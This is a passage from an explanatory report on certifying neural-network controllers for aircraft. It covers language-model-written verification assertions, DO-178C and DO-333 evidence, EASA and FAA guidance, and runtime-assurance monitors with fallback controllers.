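Language models can also write the checks. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave two models the requirements and C code for nine aerospace control components. The models turned each requirement into assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point in the program. The model checker ESBMC then tested whether the code could violate them. Like any proof tool, it could not check whether an assertion expressed the requirement.

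In the spacecraft example, the antenna must be within 1 degree of Earth during transmission. If a language model writes an assertion that allows 10 degrees, the code may satisfy it, and a monitor built from it would accept "slew, fire, transmit", even though the antenna is then off by 3 degrees. An assertion that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strict, which usually causes visible failures.

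In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend treating language models as assistants whose specifications need independent checks. The checks cover syntax, types, whether any behaviour can satisfy the specification, whether each part traces back to a requirement, and whether the specification fits the system's observed behaviour. The 10-degree rule has valid syntax and types, and many behaviours satisfy it. Tracing it back to the requirement should reveal the error, and so would testing it on a plan known to be bad.

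If an engineer has written the correct rule formally, a solver can test whether the language model's version implies it. Here the solver would return a 3-degree error as a counterexample. If the language model also writes the monitor's code, the engineer can prove that the code matches the rule, as CopilotVerifier does for compiled monitors. But if the requirement exists only in English, a person still has to decide whether the formal rule means the same thing.

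## What aviation authorities accept as evidence

A learned controller can fly in a passenger aircraft only if the aviation authority accepts the evidence for it, and authorities judge evidence against published standards. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, calls it ED-12C. The evidence required depends on the worst effect a software error could have.

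| Assurance level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | hazardous | every decision, with each of its outcomes |
| C | major | every statement |
| D | minor | no requirement |
| E | no effect on safety | no requirement |

A hazardous failure may seriously injure or kill a few people. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload.

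### Requirements, tests and coverage

Under DO-178C, engineers break the system's requirements down into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them. At the higher software levels, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must lead to code and tests. Engineers then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or no requirement called for that code. For the rule "if the aircraft is low and descending, sound the alarm", level A needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

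Full coverage is almost no evidence that a neural network is correct. The spacecraft's two-neuron network computes u = 1 − ReLU(s + 1) + ReLU(s − 1). The program runs it with a short loop that adds up each neuron's inputs and sets negative sums to zero. A single test at s = 0 achieves full coverage, even for level A, because it runs every line and gives every decision both outcomes: one neuron's sum is 1 and the other's is −1. If training had left the last weight at 2 instead of 1, the test would still pass, but at s = 2 the network would command 0 instead of the full thrust of −1 needed to turn the spacecraft back.

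Learned controllers also lack full traceability. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that the trained network takes the place of the most detailed requirements. Engineers can trace the code to the weights and check that it does the right arithmetic, but they can't trace the weights to any requirement for the aircraft. They also struggle to list the ways the network might fail, which a normal safety analysis requires.

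### What a proof may replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace many reviews and tests with formal proofs. For example, they may prove that a function's code meets its detailed requirements instead of testing the function. The method must be sound, the requirements must be written in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and engineers must justify every assumption. If they rely on a tool's output without checking it independently, they must also show that the tool is trustworthy, a process called tool qualification. They must still run some tests on the flight computer.

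Structural coverage only measures tests, so engineers who use proofs also need a substitute for it. They have to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts.

A network verifier can prove that every command lies in an envelope, but this requirement alone isn't a complete set of requirements. In the braking example, a network that always brakes fully would satisfy it. Engineers train a network partly because they can't write down the right output for every input. Qualifying the verifier would also be difficult, since some tools reported false proofs in the 2025 competition. A monitor that evaluates a few inequalities fits DO-333 much better, because engineers can specify it completely and its code is short.

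### Assuring the learned component itself

One way to get approval is to provide other evidence where requirements can't be linked to weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this learning assurance, and it covers the data, the training and the trained model. Under Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, applicants define the conditions in which the network will operate and provide a way to detect inputs outside them. They also estimate how much worse the network will perform on new data than on the data used to develop it, and allow a margin for the difference. If the safety assessment is quantitative, they convert the error rates into failure probabilities.

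EASA acknowledges that such error rates are averages. This is a serious limitation because a good average can hide poor performance in the situations that matter most, as it did for the ACAS Xu networks, which matched their table well except where the table's advisory was a turn.

For now, EASA also prohibits a learned component from containing any item at level A or B, because operational experience is limited and EASA has no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

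The European rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (plan reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The second proposal isn't among the recent work that EASA (2026) lists in a paper for a September conference.

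The same list includes a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. It extends the guidance to operations with no person present and to reinforcement learning, the method used to train the docking and racing-car controllers.

The FAA's roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements for applicants. It separates learned systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which keep changing. The FAA gives learning systems, such as NASA's adaptive F-15 controller, lower priority than learned systems, such as InnoCube's network. The FAA wants to begin with functions whose failure would have minor effects, and with experimental and small uncrewed aircraft.

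For now, the FAA agrees on the criteria with each applicant in project-specific papers. It scheduled position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but set no date for the advisory circulars, which would tell all applicants what it accepts. It estimated that authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029.

The FAA is also studying a more general approach, the Overarching Properties, with NASA. An applicant would argue that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, that the system behaves as specified, and that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers the last of these the largest challenge for AI. For a network, it again requires the applicant to account for behaviour on untried inputs.

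Both authorities are counting on industry standards to supply the details. The main one is ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, which a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing for aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released that month, still lists it as under development.

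### Bounding the component from outside

The other way is to surround the learned component with conventional parts that can meet the existing standards. ASTM International, another standards body, describes this approach in F3269, its standard practice for runtime assurance in aircraft. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) compare the 2021 edition of F3269 with recommendations they wrote for NASA to inform the FAA and the standards bodies. The recommendations are preliminary and not binding, but they largely agree with F3269.

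Brat and Pai would require the following:

- The monitor's conditions come from the system's requirements and safety analysis, and engineers can trace them to the code and back. The monitor checks its own inputs and detects a coming violation early enough to act.
- The fallback is ready whenever the monitor calls on it, and engineers have verified that it is safe from any state in which that can happen.
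- Switching between the controllers doesn't make the aircraft unstable.
- A fault that disables the learned controller doesn't also disable the monitor or the fallback.

They would set the monitor's assurance level by the worst outcome it has to prevent, and never below the level of the controller it watches. F3269 similarly leaves the level to the system safety analysis.

### A worked allocation

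A bad command from a learned autopilot could fly a passenger aircraft into the ground, so by itself the autopilot would need level A, which EASA's limit rules out for a learned component. With a monitor and fallback, a crash requires both a dangerous command from the network and a failure of the monitor or fallback to deal with it.

EASA points applicants to ARP4754, an SAE guideline, for allocating levels. When a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, the guideline allows either level A for one part and at least level C for the other, or level B for both. EASA's limit excludes the second option, and Brat and Pai's rule excludes giving level A to the network and C to the monitor. This leaves level A for the monitor and level C for the network.

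| Part | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and input checks for the monitor | A | failure analysis, fault tests, independence from the network's inputs |
| Monitor and switch | A | proved envelope, traced requirements, full coverage or proof under DO-333, bound on the worst delay |
| Fallback controller | A | stability margins, proof of recovery from every handover state |
| Trained network | C | representative data, measured performance and robustness, network verification where feasible |
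| Code that runs the network | C | DO-178C at level C, traced to the network's description |

The levels describe how thoroughly engineers have looked for design errors. They are not failure probabilities, so engineers cannot multiply level A by level C to get a crash rate.

The allocation is valid only if the two parts are independent, so a shared sensor or simulator can undermine it. EASA asks applicants to check that supposedly independent items don't make correlated errors. It also forbids lowering the level of any item inside a learned component, including the conventional code that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs. The monitor therefore probably has to be a separate part of the system for the allocation to be acceptable.

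### Takeovers as a hazard

The disagreement is about how much evidence the network still needs once it has a monitor. As Brat and Pai describe it, F3269 supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through the traditional development process. The safety argument for a monitor and fallback supports this view, because that argument holds whatever the learned controller does.

Brat and Pai disagree, arguing that a monitor doesn't relieve the developer of any obligation to assure the controller. Their reasons are that the combined system has to be safe, and that a well-made controller gives protection if the parts interact in unforeseen ways. They note that F3269 itself warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design, and argue that nobody can tell whether a design is poor without assurance objectives.

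Frequent takeovers strengthen their case. ARP4754 accounts for this by requiring that, in the A-and-C option, the second part's level also match the worst effect its own errors could have. When the monitor is working, that effect is usually a takeover. If a takeover means a firm climb and a brief increase in the pilots' workload, the effect is major and level C is enough. If a sudden pull-up during the approach could seriously injure someone standing in the cabin, the effect is hazardous and the network needs level B. EASA would then reject the design unless the engineers made takeovers gentler or stopped using the network during the approach.

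The rate of takeovers also matters. The FAA's usual limit for a major failure condition is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which would allow about one takeover in 100,000 hours. Like the limit for catastrophic failures, it fits a network imperfectly but gives a useful scale. Showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a takeover, which a hundred aircraft could fly in a year at 3,000 hours each. This test is demanding but possible, unlike the equivalent test for a catastrophic condition.

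A monitor can therefore justify a lower assurance level for the learned controller, but the effects of the monitor's takeovers limit how low that level can be. The developer still has to show that takeovers are rare, and can do so with tests and service records, without analyzing the network's weights. EASA takes a similar position. It lets changes in the system's architecture make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

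The FAA hasn't settled the matter. Its roadmap lists three questions about runtime assurance: whether the monitor's model is correct, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup isn't the primary controller if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer to the last question is that the backup does less, as InnoCube's did. If a backup flew the aircraft as well as the network did, the network would be hard to justify.

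*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report on American research from 2021 to 2024, covers runtime assurance among other methods but doesn't treat it as sufficient either. The report still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

### What has been approved

Monitors have a long record in aviation. Brat and Pai cite receivers that check GPS signals against each other, engine health monitoring and Auto GCAS. These monitors check conventional equipment or human pilots. The Air Force, not a civil authority, put Auto GCAS into service.

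ACAS X is the nearest civil precedent for a learned decision function. It already has published standards, and the FAA says that machine learning produced the system's risk models. But ACAS X uses a table, and engineers can inspect a table's entries in a way that they can't inspect a neural network's weights.

None of these standards and guidance documents mentions a neural network that an authority has approved to control a passenger aircraft. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that AI already supports airline operations but still faces certification challenges in safety-critical roles. An approved network could still exist, because the FAA agrees on criteria with one applicant at a time and a network with a minor function might attract little notice. The flights of InnoCube, the X-62A and Merlin Labs' Cessna were demonstrations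 or tests, and permission for a test flight does not cover passenger service.
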